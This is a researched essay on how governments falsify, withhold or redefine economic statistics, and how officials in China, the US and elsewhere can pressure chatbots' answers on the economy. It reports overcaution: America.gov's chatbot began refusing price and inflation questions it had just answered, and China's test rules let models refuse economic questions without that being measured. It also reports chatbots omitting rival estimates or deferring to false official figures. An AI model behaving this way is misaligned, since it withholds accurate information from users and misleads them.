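Greece then set up a more independent statistical office and in August 2010 appointed Andreas Georgiou, an economist from the IMF, to run it. That November the office put the 2009 deficit at 15.4%, and Eurostat accepted the figure without the reservations it had attached to earlier Greek data. Some Greek politicians and former statistical officials accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify austerity. Prosecutors charged him in 2013, and the courts dismissed and reopened the main case several times before dropping it.

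In 2017 a court convicted Georgiou on one lesser charge, breach of duty, for sending the revised figures to Eurostat without a vote by the office's board. He received a two-year suspended sentence. The European standards for official statistics make the head of the office responsible for such decisions, and a board vote is a poor way to measure a deficit. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had violated Georgiou's right to a fair trial.

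The people who produced Greece's false statistics faced little legal trouble while the figures were false, but the person who corrected them spent over a decade in court. Official behaviour can therefore mislead anyone who uses it to judge whether statistics are honest. The case may also deter statisticians elsewhere from making unwelcome revisions.

### The United States

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000 in total. Within hours President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and alleged without giving evidence that the figures had been rigged. The commissioner does not calculate the estimates. Large revisions are a normal result of the bureau's method, which is to publish a first estimate before many employers have replied and correct it when they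 do.

Trump's first choice as successor, the economist E.J. Antoni, had harshly criticized the bureau. The White House withdrew his nomination at the end of September, and in January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau.

The damage to the data since then has come mainly from missing information. The bureau had already stopped collecting prices in a few cities in 2025 because it lacked staff. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, it could not run its surveys, so it never published an unemployment rate or a full consumer price index for October. To fill the gap in its rent data, it used a method that in effect treated rents as flat that month, which lowered measured annual inflation for some time afterwards. The bureau disclosed the method, and economists openly criticized it.

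Nobody has shown that the bureau falsified a figure, either before McEntarfer's dismissal or because of it. In February 2026 the bureau cut its estimate of job growth in 2025, Trump's first year back in office, from 584,000 to 181,000. This is some evidence against falsification, since an agency shading its numbers to please the president would be very unlikely to make such a revision. But outsiders did not have this evidence in August 2025, and analysts quoted by Gordon expected businesses to become more reluctant to invest if they began to doubt the data.

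### China

In 2023 unemployment among Chinese people aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3%, and the National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing the figure. As Gordon recounts, the bureau said the measurement needed adjusting. The bureau resumed the series a few months later, excluding students, and the first new figure, for December 2023, was 14.9%.

Excluding students from the count can lower the youth unemployment rate even if nobody finds a job. Suppose 1,000 young people are working or looking for work, and 200 of them are students. If 93 of the students and 120 of the other 800 cannot find a job, the rate is 213 in 1,000, or 21.3%. Without the students, it is 120 in 800, or 15%.

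The new definition is defensible, since a student who wants weekend work is in a different position from a graduate with no income, but its timing made it suspicious. A statistical office that wants to avoid suspicion can publish the old and new series side by side for a year or two, so users can see how much of the fall comes from the definition. Without that, a chatbot asked whether Chinese youth unemployment has improved since 2023 may compare 21.3% under the old definition with a later figure under the new one and report an improvement. Youth unemployment was still high under the new definition, at just under 18% in July 2025.

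The argument over China's GDP is harder to settle because GDP is harder to measure. *China's Economy*, a Rhodium Group report (Rosen, Wright et al., 2025), compares two official series on investment. Spending on fixed assets, such as factories, roads and housing, was 11% lower from July to November 2025 than a year earlier. Yet the official GDP accounts through the third quarter showed investment still adding 0.9 percentage points to growth.

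| Contribution to China's GDP growth in 2025, in percentage points | Official, first three quarters | Rhodium, full year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumption | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Investment | 0.9 | −1.2 to −0.7 |
| Net exports | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Total growth | 5.2% | 2.5% to 3.0% |

Investment accounts for most of the difference between the two totals. For net exports, which China's trading partners also record, Rhodium's estimate is slightly higher than the official one.

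The two investment series measure different things. The fixed-asset figures include purchases of land and second-hand equipment, and the GDP accounts include changes in stocks of unsold goods. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it can explain so large a gap, and they report that the statistics bureau has not explained the gap. They also think the fixed-asset series is unreliable, because it failed for years to reflect the collapse of the property market. If local officials used to overstate investment and have now stopped, the recorded fall would be too steep, and the true figure would lie between the two series. The mismatch is good evidence that something is wrong with at least one series, but it does not establish that the GDP figure was falsified or that Rhodium's estimate is correct.

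False figures can also originate below the central government and mislead it. The political risk analyst Dan Wang told Gordon that Chinese businesses underreport to avoid taxes, while local officials overreport to win promotion. In December 2025 the *People's Daily* quoted Xi Jinping telling local officials to stop advancing their careers by inflating growth.

Analysts who distrust China's official GDP figures have long looked for substitutes. In 2010 *The Economist* combined railway cargo, electricity use and bank loans into a "Li Keqiang index". It was named after the future premier, who, according to a leaked American memo, preferred those indicators to official output figures. Satellite measurements have the advantage of not relying on anyone in the country to report them.

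### Comparing reported growth with light at night

When an economy grows, people light more streets, shops and factories, and satellites record the increase. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) uses this light to improve growth estimates for countries with poor national accounts, and recommends giving roughly equal weight to official growth and growth predicted from light.

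Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, turned the method into a test of honesty. If governments everywhere report growth equally honestly, the same increase in light should go with the same increase in reported GDP, whether a country is democratic or not. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), sets out the basic regression:

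ln(GDP) = β × ln(light) + γ × A + θ × A × ln(light) + country effect + year effect + error

The variable A is a country's autocracy score in a given year, with 0 for the freest. The country effect absorbs anything fixed about a place, such as a habit of leaving street lamps on, and the year effect absorbs anything that changes for every country at once. Because GDP and light are in logarithms, β is an elasticity, meaning that in the freest countries 1% more light goes with β% more reported GDP. In a country with score A, it goes with (β + θA)% more. If θ is zero, autocracy makes no difference to the relationship. Martinez found that θ was positive, so autocracies reported more growth for the same increase in light.

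This gives an estimate of exaggeration only if true growth produces the same amount of light under every kind of government. Reported growth in an autocracy is then too high by a factor of (β + θA) ÷ β, relative to the freest countries. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.30 and that θA is 0.105 for some dictatorship. If light grows by 10%, a free country reports about 3% growth and the dictatorship reports about 4.05%. The ratio is 1.35, so the dictatorship overstates its growth by 35%.

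That is also Martinez's main estimate, from data on 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, gives the example of a government that reports true growth of 2% as 2.7%. After 20 years at those rates, the reported economy would be about 15% larger than the real one. The earlier version of Martinez's paper, which used a shorter period, estimated that the most autocratic regimes inflated growth by a factor of between 1.15 and 1.3. Magee and Doces, in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, also compared reported growth with night-time light and estimated that dictatorships overstate annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

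Martinez found that differences in the mix of industries, urbanization and access to electricity did not explain the result. These differences could have mattered because autocracies may grow in ways that produce less light, such as by expanding their mines or armies. Differences in income and statistical capacity did not explain the result either, which suggests that it does not come from honest mistakes by weak statistical offices.

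The pattern of the exaggeration is more persuasive than these checks. In Martinez's earlier version, it was larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election, when a government has most to gain from good figures. Poor countries qualify for grants and cheap loans from the World Bank only while their income is below a threshold, so they have a reason not to look richer than they are. Among countries that began below the threshold, the exaggeration appeared only after they had crossed it. A difference in street lighting would not naturally follow elections and aid rules. The exaggeration also appeared only in investment and government spending, for which the state supplies the information, and not in private consumption or trade. Rhodium likewise mostly disputes China's investment figures, although it also disputes part of the consumption figure.

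Light is still a crude measure of output. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) found that light and local economic activity grow almost in proportion in Italy and the United States, and roughly so in Brazil. In Indonesia the relationship was weaker for small areas and closer to proportional for larger ones. The paper warns against applying the method mechanically to poorer, agricultural, informal or dimly lit economies, and many autocracies have such economies. This weakens the assumption that light responds to growth in the same way everywhere, but it does not refute Martinez, who compares changes within whole countries.

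The estimate is also an average across autocracies, so it doesn't show how much any one country exaggerates. Dividing China's official 5% growth by 1.35 gives 3.7%, but that is right only if China exaggerates exactly as much as the average autocracy. Martinez lists some studies that argue Chinese growth is overstated and others that find no manipulation, or even understatement. A chatbot could fairly tell a user that autocracies tend to exaggerate growth, and cite this research, but it should not use the average to correct a particular country's figure.

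### Five tactics, and their counterparts for AI providers

The national cases involve five tactics, and several governments used more than one.

| Tactic | Cases | Closest counterpart for an AI provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falsifying a figure | Argentina; Greece before 2010 | An order to state a false figure, though a deferential chatbot will repeat one without any order |
| Withholding a figure | China's youth unemployment, 2023 | A refusal, or an answer that omits a figure the model has |
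| Redefining a figure | China's youth unemployment, from the December 2023 figure | An answer that compares the old and new series as if they were one |
| Dismissing or prosecuting statisticians | Argentina, Greece, Turkey, United States | Pressure on a company to remove the staff who decide how its model answers |
| Punishing rival publishers | Argentina, Turkey, Tanzania | A fine, complaint or threat over an answer that gives a rival estimate |

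Of these methods, punishing rival publishers applies most directly to AI systems, because a chatbot that gives an independent estimate is doing what the Argentine consultancies did. The laws would need little change. Argentina used a law against deceiving consumers, and a regulator could apply such a law to a chatbot's answer without mentioning politics. The original wording of Tanzania's law covered publishing in general. The Argentine fines also suggest that punishing publishers works well even when it is unlawful, since most of the economists stopped publishing their estimates long before the courts ruled. An AI company would probably give in sooner than a consultancy that sells inflation estimates, because it would lose only one kind of answer among thousands, while the consultancy would lose its product.

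A government that falsifies or redefines a statistic does not need to contact the AI provider to spread it through chatbots. Once the statistical office publishes the number, any chatbot that defers to official figures will repeat it. Withholding a statistic can work the same way, because a model cannot report a figure that nobody has published. Withholding becomes suppression only if the chatbot also omits the last published rate and the date when publication stopped.

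Of the methods used against statistical offices, dismissal has the weakest parallel at AI companies. A president can fire the head of a statistical office directly, but to remove a private company's staff would have to act through its owners, licences or contracts. Still, other people would draw the same lesson from a dismissal in either case. American officials have also criticized private economists and companies over economic forecasts and prices, and China has silenced commentators who were pessimistic about growth.

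These cases are a poor guide to how often governments manipulate statistics, because they are the ones that came to light. Argentina's falsification was enormous and lasted for years, in a country with online supermarket prices, former officials willing to talk, an opposition in Congress and eventually a new government that admitted the problem. Greece had to let Eurostat examine its accounts. A government that took one percentage point off inflation for six months before an election would probably not be caught. *Online and official price indexes* found that online and official inflation in Venezuela differed by almost two points with no sign of manipulation, so comparing the two could not have detected a lie of that size.

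The sample is also skewed in the other direction. Accusations are much easier to make than to prove, and a rival estimate far from the official rate, such as ENAG's, gets more attention than one that confirms it. Politicians who disliked Georgiou's and McEntarfer's numbers accused them of rigging. A count that treated every public accusation as a case of manipulation would wrongly include both of them as manipulators.

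The record for chatbots is likely to be even thinner. Cavallo could test years of official inflation figures because he had a database of grocery prices. Outsiders rarely have a comparable record of what a chatbot told its users about inflation last year, so if a company changed the chatbot's answers after a call from a ministry, they would have little to compare the new answers with.

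## Chinese controls on economic pessimism, from economists to chatbots

China's censors have restricted gloomy commentary on the economy for at least a decade, and its internet regulator decides which chatbots may launch. China is therefore a likely place for officials to put pressure on chatbots' answers about the economy. But its published rules for chatbots do not mention economic pessimism. A draft from April 2023 banned content that might upset "economic order", but the final text three months later left out that ban.

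### Journalists, economists and influencers

Outsiders know what Chinese censors tell newsrooms mainly from leaks. The economy was the second most censored subject of breaking news in 2015, up from seventh the year before, according to a Freedom House analysis of 75 leaked directives described in The Diplomat. The Chinese stock market plunged several times that year. Censorship tightened again in 2018, during the trade war with the United States, and in 2021, during the pandemic. In August 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, began a two-month campaign against accounts that "maliciously" misrepresented the economy, including some that republished foreign commentary. Leaked directives are not a random sample, but the timing fits Guriev and Treisman's prediction that rulers rely more on censorship in hard times.

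Using official statistics did not reliably protect economic content from censorship. In June 2023 nine charts that Sohu News had posted on the social network Weibo, on subjects such as poverty and youth unemployment, were replaced by blank grey boxes. The charts mostly used government figures. Soon afterwards several platforms removed a talk and an article about research by the scholar Qiu Fengxian, who had found that 60% of the migrant workers she surveyed had no pension. State television had covered her book weeks earlier. A chatbot that quoted only official figures could therefore still produce content that Chinese censors would remove.

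That June, Weibo also blocked Wu Xiaobo, a financial commentator with nearly five million followers. Unusually, the company gave a reason, accusing him of spreading "negative and harmful information" and citing his claims about unemployment and the securities market.

Professional economists came under pressure that summer too. *Chinese economists are being warned not to decry the economy* (Mendoza, 2023) summarizes a Financial Times report in which academics, think-tank researchers and brokerage analysts described pressure to present economic news positively. Reuters had reported that Chinese companies seeking to list shares abroad had to leave certain risks out of their documents or lose approval to list. The state could pressure an AI company that needs a licence in the same way.

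China's leadership made optimism an explicit policy in December 2023, when the annual Central Economic Work Conference, which sets economic priorities for the coming year, called for stronger economic propaganda and for officials to praise the economy's bright prospects. This account comes from *「中国経済光明論」の宣伝強化と中国経済の悲観的見通しの公表制限の動向* (2024), a briefing by the Japanese trade-security centre CISTEC on China's limits on pessimistic forecasts.

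Three days after the conference, the Ministry of State Security, China's top intelligence agency, posted a warning on WeChat, the country's main messaging app. The Japan Times reports that the ministry accused some people of trying to "denigrate China's economy" through "false narratives", and promised to strengthen "economic propaganda and public opinion guidance". Chinascope, which translates Chinese-language material, published an extract in which the ministry also promised to crack down on crimes against economic security.

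The phrases reported in the foreign press do not distinguish false narratives from accurate but unwelcome forecasts. CISTEC traces the ministry's warning to rules under the Counter-Espionage Law, so analysts who write for foreign clients could face worse penalties than having a post deleted. Chinascope cites self-censorship at the investment bank CICC as one effect. By February 2024, readers could no longer open some economic analysis from Caixin and Yicai, two of China's main financial news outlets, according to a Wall Street Journal report that CISTEC summarizes.

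Some of the later cases are hard to interpret. Zhu Hengpeng, an economist at a leading state think tank, reportedly disappeared in April 2024 after disparaging the economy in a private WeChat group. But Freedom House notes that by some accounts he had also referred to Xi Jinping's mortality, which would be dangerous regardless of the state of the economy. The removal of a WeChat article is clearer evidence, because the article was about a survey showing that people felt pessimistic about the economy.

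In December 2024, WeChat blocked the public accounts of two brokerage economists, Gao Shanwen and Fu Peng, after they gave pessimistic speeches. Fu had described weak consumer demand, and Gao had argued that official figures overstated recent growth. Gao's argument matters more for chatbots, because a good answer about Chinese growth would mention rival estimates like his.

In September 2025 the CAC began a campaign against posts that polarize people, spread panic, incite hostility or exaggerate negative feelings. Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025) describes three well-known influencers whose accounts the censors restricted. One of them, Hu Chenfeng, films how much food a given sum buys. In 2023 he went shopping with a 78-year-old woman whose pension was 107 yuan ($15) a month, and the video disappeared within hours.

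Hu's 2025 ban may not have been economic censorship, although it looks like it. His newer videos had been much milder. After the ban, Communist Party officials in Zhejiang province complained about his habit of calling good things "Apple" and shoddy things "Android", which they considered divisive and insulting to Chinese phone makers. The censors gave no reasons in any of the three cases, and the other two influencers have since returned.

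By 2026 editors were turning down economic stories before a censor saw them. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese journalism, published interviews with reporters, most under pseudonyms. A financial journalist in Beijing listed subjects his outlet had marked for "caution" since early 2025, including the property slump, falling household incomes and layoffs. Another reporter proposed a story about new flats on sale at half price, and his editor asked whether it could be about government support or a market recovery instead. A retired propaganda official gave the approved terms, "flexible employment" for unemployment and "personnel optimization" for layoffs, and said the aim was to avoid panic, not to deny the problem.

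One of the scholars interviewed, Sun Shu, said that economic censorship has no single red line. Platforms usually allow a story of individual hardship, but they limit the reach of posts when many similar stories appear together or when a post describes a general downturn. This partly agrees with King and colleagues' finding that Chinese censors care most about collective action.

A user who asks a chatbot how the Chinese economy is doing is asking for a judgment on the general trend, which is what platforms restrict most. But chatbot answers are private, so they accumulate in public only if users post screenshots.

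These controls discourage pessimism but do not eliminate it. In *China's economic challenges*, Browne (2026) reports that the vast majority of the Chinese economists he approached refused to speak on the record. But Ning Zhu, a finance professor in Shanghai, told him openly that house prices had fallen about 40% from their peak and would probably not bottom out in 2026.

### "Economic order" in the rules for chatbots

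The CAC published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. Article 4 prohibits false information and also "content that may upset economic order or social order", in the translation by Stanford University's DigiChina, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The second phrase could cover content that was true and had not upset anything yet. For example, if a chatbot accurately reported China's official growth rate for 2024, 5%, alongside Rhodium's estimate of 2.8%, a regulator could still have argued that the answer might unsettle investors.

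The final text, which the CAC and six other regulators issued in July 2023, does not contain the phrase "economic order". In AGORA's archived copy of an English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 4 prohibits content that harms "the nation's image" or undermines social stability, neither of which the draft mentioned. It also replaces "false information" with "fake and harmful information", which is a narrower category if it means information that is both fake and harmful. The final article also covers anything that other laws and regulations prohibit.

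The regulators may have thought the phrase too broad, or unnecessary because another law already contained it. They also removed a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and a requirement for users to register under their real names, according to the Library of Congress' legal summary *China* (2023). The change to Article 4 may therefore have been part of a general softening of the draft, so it is weak evidence that regulators had decided to leave economic answers alone.

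The phrase already appeared in the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. Legislators amended the law in October 2025, adding an article on AI, but kept the phrase. In the translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), Article 13 forbids people to use networks for "fabricating or disseminating false information to disrupt economic order or social order". This clause also applies to chatbots, because the rules for generative AI prohibit whatever other laws prohibit. The clause is much narrower than the draft because it covers only false information. An invented report that a bank has failed would be an obvious violation, and most countries would want a chatbot to avoid producing one.

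But the clause's effect depends on who decides what is false. A regulator who accepts the official growth rate of 5% must consider Rhodium's figure of 2.8% false. The Ministry of State Security's phrase "false narratives" suggests that some officials already call pessimism in general "false".

The phrase "economic order" was added and then removed a second time in rules for AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship or emotional support. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services* (2025) that the December 2025 draft banned "rumors that disrupt economic and social order". The final rules of April 2026, translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), ban spreading rumours without mentioning economic order. This time the deletion widened the ban, since a rumour no longer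 has to disrupt anything. The rules do not apply to services that simply answer questions, so they matter little for someone who asks a general chatbot about inflation.

| Text | Wording closest to economic commentary | Could it cover an accurate but gloomy answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft rules for generative AI, April 2023 | Content that may upset economic or social order | Yes |
| Final rules for generative AI, July 2023 | Harm to the nation's image; fake and harmful information; anything other laws prohibit | Possibly, as harm to the nation's image |
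| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2025 | False information that disrupts economic or social order | Only if officials call it false |
| Draft rules for AI companions, December 2025 | Rumours that disrupt economic and social order | Only if officials call it a rumour |
| Final rules for AI companions, April 2026 | Rumours | Only if officials call it a rumour |

### Registration and testing

A company must register a chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public. Article 17 of the final rules requires this for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a description regulators can easily apply to a general chatbot. To register, the company assesses the safety of its service and files details of its algorithm with the authorities. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, reports that 611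 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

For the assessment, companies follow the national standard on basic safety requirements that took effect in November 2025. Its number is GB/T 45654-2025, and it developed out of a technical document of February 2024 called TC260-003. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard. Five of its 31 listed risks could catch economic analysis:

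- content that endangers national security and interests or harms the national image
- content that undermines national unity and social stability
- false and harmful information
- other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, which brings in the "economic order" clause of the Cybersecurity Law
- for financial information services and other sensitive uses, inaccurate content grossly at odds with "mainstream perception"

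The phrase "mainstream perception" also appears in the main body of the standard, where it applies to every service. Providers must use technical measures to bring the data and wording of their answers closer to the mainstream perception. This favours the official figure for China's growth rate. A company could comply by training its model to leave out Rhodium's estimate, even if no official had asked it to.

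Testing starts with a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks. The company draws at least 1,000 of them at random, puts them to the model and checks whether at least 90% of the answers pass. It also tests at least 300 questions from each of two other banks, one of questions the model must refuse and one of harmless questions it must not refuse. CEIAS reports that the model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions, and that companies most likely write these questions themselves.

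The pass mark alone puts little pressure on companies to restrict what their models say about the economy. Suppose a company's bank has 2,000 questions, including the required minimum of 50 on harm to the national image. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of these. If the model gave a forbidden answer to all 25, it would lose 2.5 percentage points and could still pass easily. A company that makes its model cautious about the economy is probably more worried about a screenshot of an answer going viral after launch than about failing the test.

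The test for excessive refusal also does little to protect economic answers, because the economy is not among the subjects the standard requires the must-answer questions to cover. A company could therefore let its model refuse many reasonable questions about unemployment without ever measuring it, despite the standard's general rule against needless refusals.

Another clause could lead chatbots to follow economic policy without an order. Providers must employ monitoring staff to improve the content of answers, and these staff must keep up with national policies. Since December 2023 it has been national policy to promote a bright view of the economy, so a diligent employee might conclude that the chatbot should promote one too.

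It is unclear how strictly officials apply these requirements. GB/T standards are voluntary in principle, and the appendices that contain the risks and test methods are marked "for reference". CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts in an industry that competes fiercely and updates its models often. CEIAS regards the standard as more than advice because companies need approval to launch. For a company deciding what its chatbot may say, the need for approval probably matters more than the standard's formal status. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so they probably know what regulators expect.

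### The 2026 campaign against AI misuse

In 2026 the CAC ran a nationwide campaign against the misuse of AI. By 2 September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The CAC said that the companies behind four of China's best-known chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot, had tightened their review of training data and output.

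The targets Xinhua listed were false information made or spread with AI, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people, and content that infringes the rights of minors. The list did not include economic content. The CAC's published examples included accounts that used AI to copy the faces and voices of public figures, and sites with sexually explicit chatbot characters. Platforms also expanded their databases of manipulated faces and cloned voices.

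The campaign still shows that the CAC can get the largest chatbot companies to change how they review training data and answers. The public learned of these changes from a single sentence attributed to the regulator, with no detail on which material the companies removed or which answers changed. The term "false information" is also broad enough to cover economic rumours. If the companies did remove pessimistic economic analysis that summer, the announcement would not reveal it.

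### ChatYuan

The case closest to direct evidence predates all of China's rules specific to generative AI. Yuan Yu, a technology company in Hangzhou, launched ChatYuan on 3 February 2023 and promoted it as China's first answer to ChatGPT. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China’s online censorship?* dates the service's suspension to 9 February, while Taiwan News reports that it came three days after the launch.

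A screenshot of one of ChatYuan's answers about the economy spread widely online. The answer began by praising the "new normal", the leadership's phrase for slower but healthier growth. It then listed structural problems such as weak growth, inadequate investment, pressure on jobs and a severe property bubble, and concluded that the outlook for China's economy was "not optimistic".

The company gave two explanations for the suspension. Its first notice cited a "suspected violation of laws and regulat[ions]", as quoted by TheLowDown, a newsletter on Asian technology. A later notice blamed "system maintenance" and promised that the service would return shortly. Both explanations could be true if the company took the service down because of a complaint and then worked on its filters. Taiwan News reports that the company declined to comment and that a Hong Kong outlet expected the service to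 resume on 13 February.

Many people concluded that ChatYuan went offline because it had been too honest about the economy. Global Voices quotes a Twitter user who shared the screenshot and asked whether this was the reason. Global Voices judged the answer too negative for propaganda guidelines, under which Chinese media should promote "positive energy". The explanation is plausible, given how censors treated Wu Xiaobo a few months later, but neither the user nor Global Voices had a document or an official's statement to support it. The user also wrote after the suspension, so the shutdown may account for part of the screenshot's fame.

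ChatYuan gave other answers that could have caused trouble. It called Russia's military action in Ukraine a war of aggression, which contradicted Chinese state media. When a user adapted a slogan from the protests against pandemic controls and asked what people should say yes to if they said no to PCR tests, it answered "virus". In one screenshot it praised Xi Jinping as a great leader, and in another it rejected a question about him for containing forbidden terms.

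The chatbot rejected the question about Xi, which shows that the company had already set up a filter for political words. It apparently had none that caught a gloomy answer about the economy. The developers may have thought the subject safe, or they may have had no practical way to block it. A filter can reject every question that contains Xi's name, but rejecting every question that contains "economy" would make a general chatbot nearly useless.

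The violation may also have been unrelated to the chatbot's answers. China had regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022, and its rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or AI-altered media) had taken effect on 10 January 2023, less than four weeks before the launch. The law firm Latham & Watkins' overview, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), gives both dates. A small company rushing to launch before Baidu could easily have missed a filing or labelling requirement. The quoted notices do not name the regulation, the answer or the authority involved.

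Any of these explanations would have produced the same embarrassing screenshots, vague notice and short suspension, so the public record cannot show that the economic answer was the cause. If an official did complain about a single answer, it is at least as likely to have been the one on Ukraine, which contradicted the government outright, while ChatYuan's economic answer combined an official slogan with familiar criticisms. The regulator's message to the company could have settled the matter, as could a record of ChatYuan's answers to the same economic question before and after the service returned.

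### What officials can demand

China's existing written rules give officials enough power to change a chatbot's economic answers. A company that discovers illegal content has to stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. During an inspection, it has to explain where its training data came from and how it labelled the data. If it refuses to make corrections, regulators can suspend the service. They can also delay or reject a new model during registration.

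An official who objected to a chatbot quoting Rhodium's 2.8% estimate could call the figure false and harmful, or say that it damages the national image, and ask for a correction. The company could reply that the answer attributes the figure properly and also gives the government's 5%. It would have a reasonable case under the text of the rules, but it would be arguing with the regulator that has to approve its next model. Officials who take part in inspections must keep commercial secrets confidential, so the public might never hear about the exchange.

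The texts do not require a company to leave out the 2.8% or to be optimistic, although Article 5 of the final rules encourages content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting". It remains an inference that officials have used their powers to demand either, or that companies have anticipated such a demand. The strongest support for that inference is that the CAC both regulates chatbots and runs the campaigns against gloomy posts, and that a company is legally responsible, as the content's producer, for what its chatbot says. A firm that has seen Weibo block a commentator over claims about unemployment has reason to be careful about how its own chatbot answers questions about jobs.

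There are also reasons to doubt it. Regulators dropped "economic order" from the rules for generative AI and did not name the economy as a target in 2026, and the standard discourages needless refusals. The government wants its AI companies to succeed, and businesses will not pay for a model that cannot discuss a weak property market.

The companies' keyword libraries would probably help show whether they filter economic pessimism. Under the standard, each library should have at least 200 entries for each risk in the group that includes harm to the national image and false and harmful information. If a leaked library contained "deflation", "Gao Shanwen" or the Chinese for "real growth rate", that would be strong evidence that the company filters economic pessimism. A library without such terms would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the company could have trained the model to avoid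 the subject instead.

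## Pressure on AI companies in the United States, India and other countries

Few governments outside China require chatbots to be approved before launch, so officials there mostly pressure AI companies through letters, social media posts, phone calls and contract terms. As of early December 2026, no public report describes a government asking an AI company to change what its chatbot tells the public about inflation, jobs, tariffs or growth. Officials have pressed AI companies over what chatbots say about politicians, attacked private economic analysis unrelated to chatbots, and used their power over AI companies in disputes about weapons and security. The closest case involves a chatbot that the US government runs itself.

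### America.gov

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single entry point to federal services. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the site. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the site's chatbot draws on about 29,000 government websites and uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

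Because the chatbot relied on official sources, it contradicted the president within hours. Trump had repeatedly said that grocery prices had fallen sharply since Joe Biden's presidency. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, reports that the chatbot used official price data to reject this claim in the morning but would not answer the question by the afternoon. CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale saw a similar change overnight with a question about inflation, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). But *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, found that the chatbot was still correcting Trump on inflation on the second day.

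| Date | Question | Response | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 September, morning | Have grocery prices come way down? | No, official prices have not fallen sharply since January 2025 | Legum |
| 29 September, afternoon | The same | Refusal | Legum |
| 29 September, evening | Similar questions | Answers again | Legum |
| 29 September | Did Trump inherit the worst inflation in history? | No, it was 3% when he took office | Raw Story |
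| 30 September | The same | Refusal | Raw Story |
| 30 September | Was inflation under Biden the worst ever? | No, the official record does not support this | The Straits Times |

The price data did not change between the morning and afternoon of 29 September, so new evidence cannot explain the refusal. The chatbot had just shown it could answer, so its refusal counts as suppression in the sense used here.

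The cause is less certain. Stan recounts that the Associated Press found the site began refusing "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Staff may have added a broad instruction or filter against politics. Either could block a question about what Trump "inherited" but allow one about the highest inflation on record, which would reconcile Dale's account with AFP's. Chatbots also sometimes answer the same question differently, and a few screenshots can't rule that out. An unnamed White House official told Dale that the site would "continue to be updated", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026), but AFP could not establish whether anyone had changed the settings.

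If officials did order the change, they were changing their own service. They are not reported to have asked Google or Musk's company for anything, and they probably did not need to, since whoever runs a chatbot can usually edit its system prompt. The answers they had reason to dislike repeated the government's own statistics, which contradicted the official narrative.

### Complaints about other chatbot answers

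In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then the attorney general of Missouri, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots' rankings of presidents. According to his office's announcement, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. The announcement does not list Microsoft's Copilot among the chatbots that did so. Bailey demanded internal records on how the companies select and censor their inputs. He also said that misleading answers might break the state's consumer-protection law, and raised the possible loss of a federal "safe harbor" that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

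The ranking was an opinion, with no official figure to check it against. But an attorney general could use the same legal theory against a chatbot that quotes a private inflation estimate, much as Argentina's government did against private economists.

The best-known federal measure, the White House's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), applies only to government purchases. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". An Associated Press story, reposted by FIPA as *Trump's order to block woke AI in government*, called this the first explicit attempt by the US government to shape the ideological behaviour of AI. The order's examples concern race, sex and diversity programmes, and it does not mention economic statistics.

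The truth-seeking principle weighs against deferring to official figures when a statistic is disputed, because it requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A model that followed this would give Rhodium's estimate of Chinese growth alongside the official rate. If asked about last month's American job growth, it would mention that the first estimate often changes. A contractor that removed every private estimate to please an official would arguably be breaking the rule. The word "reliable" weakens the rule, however, because an agency that considers only official figures reliable will see no contradiction to acknowledge.

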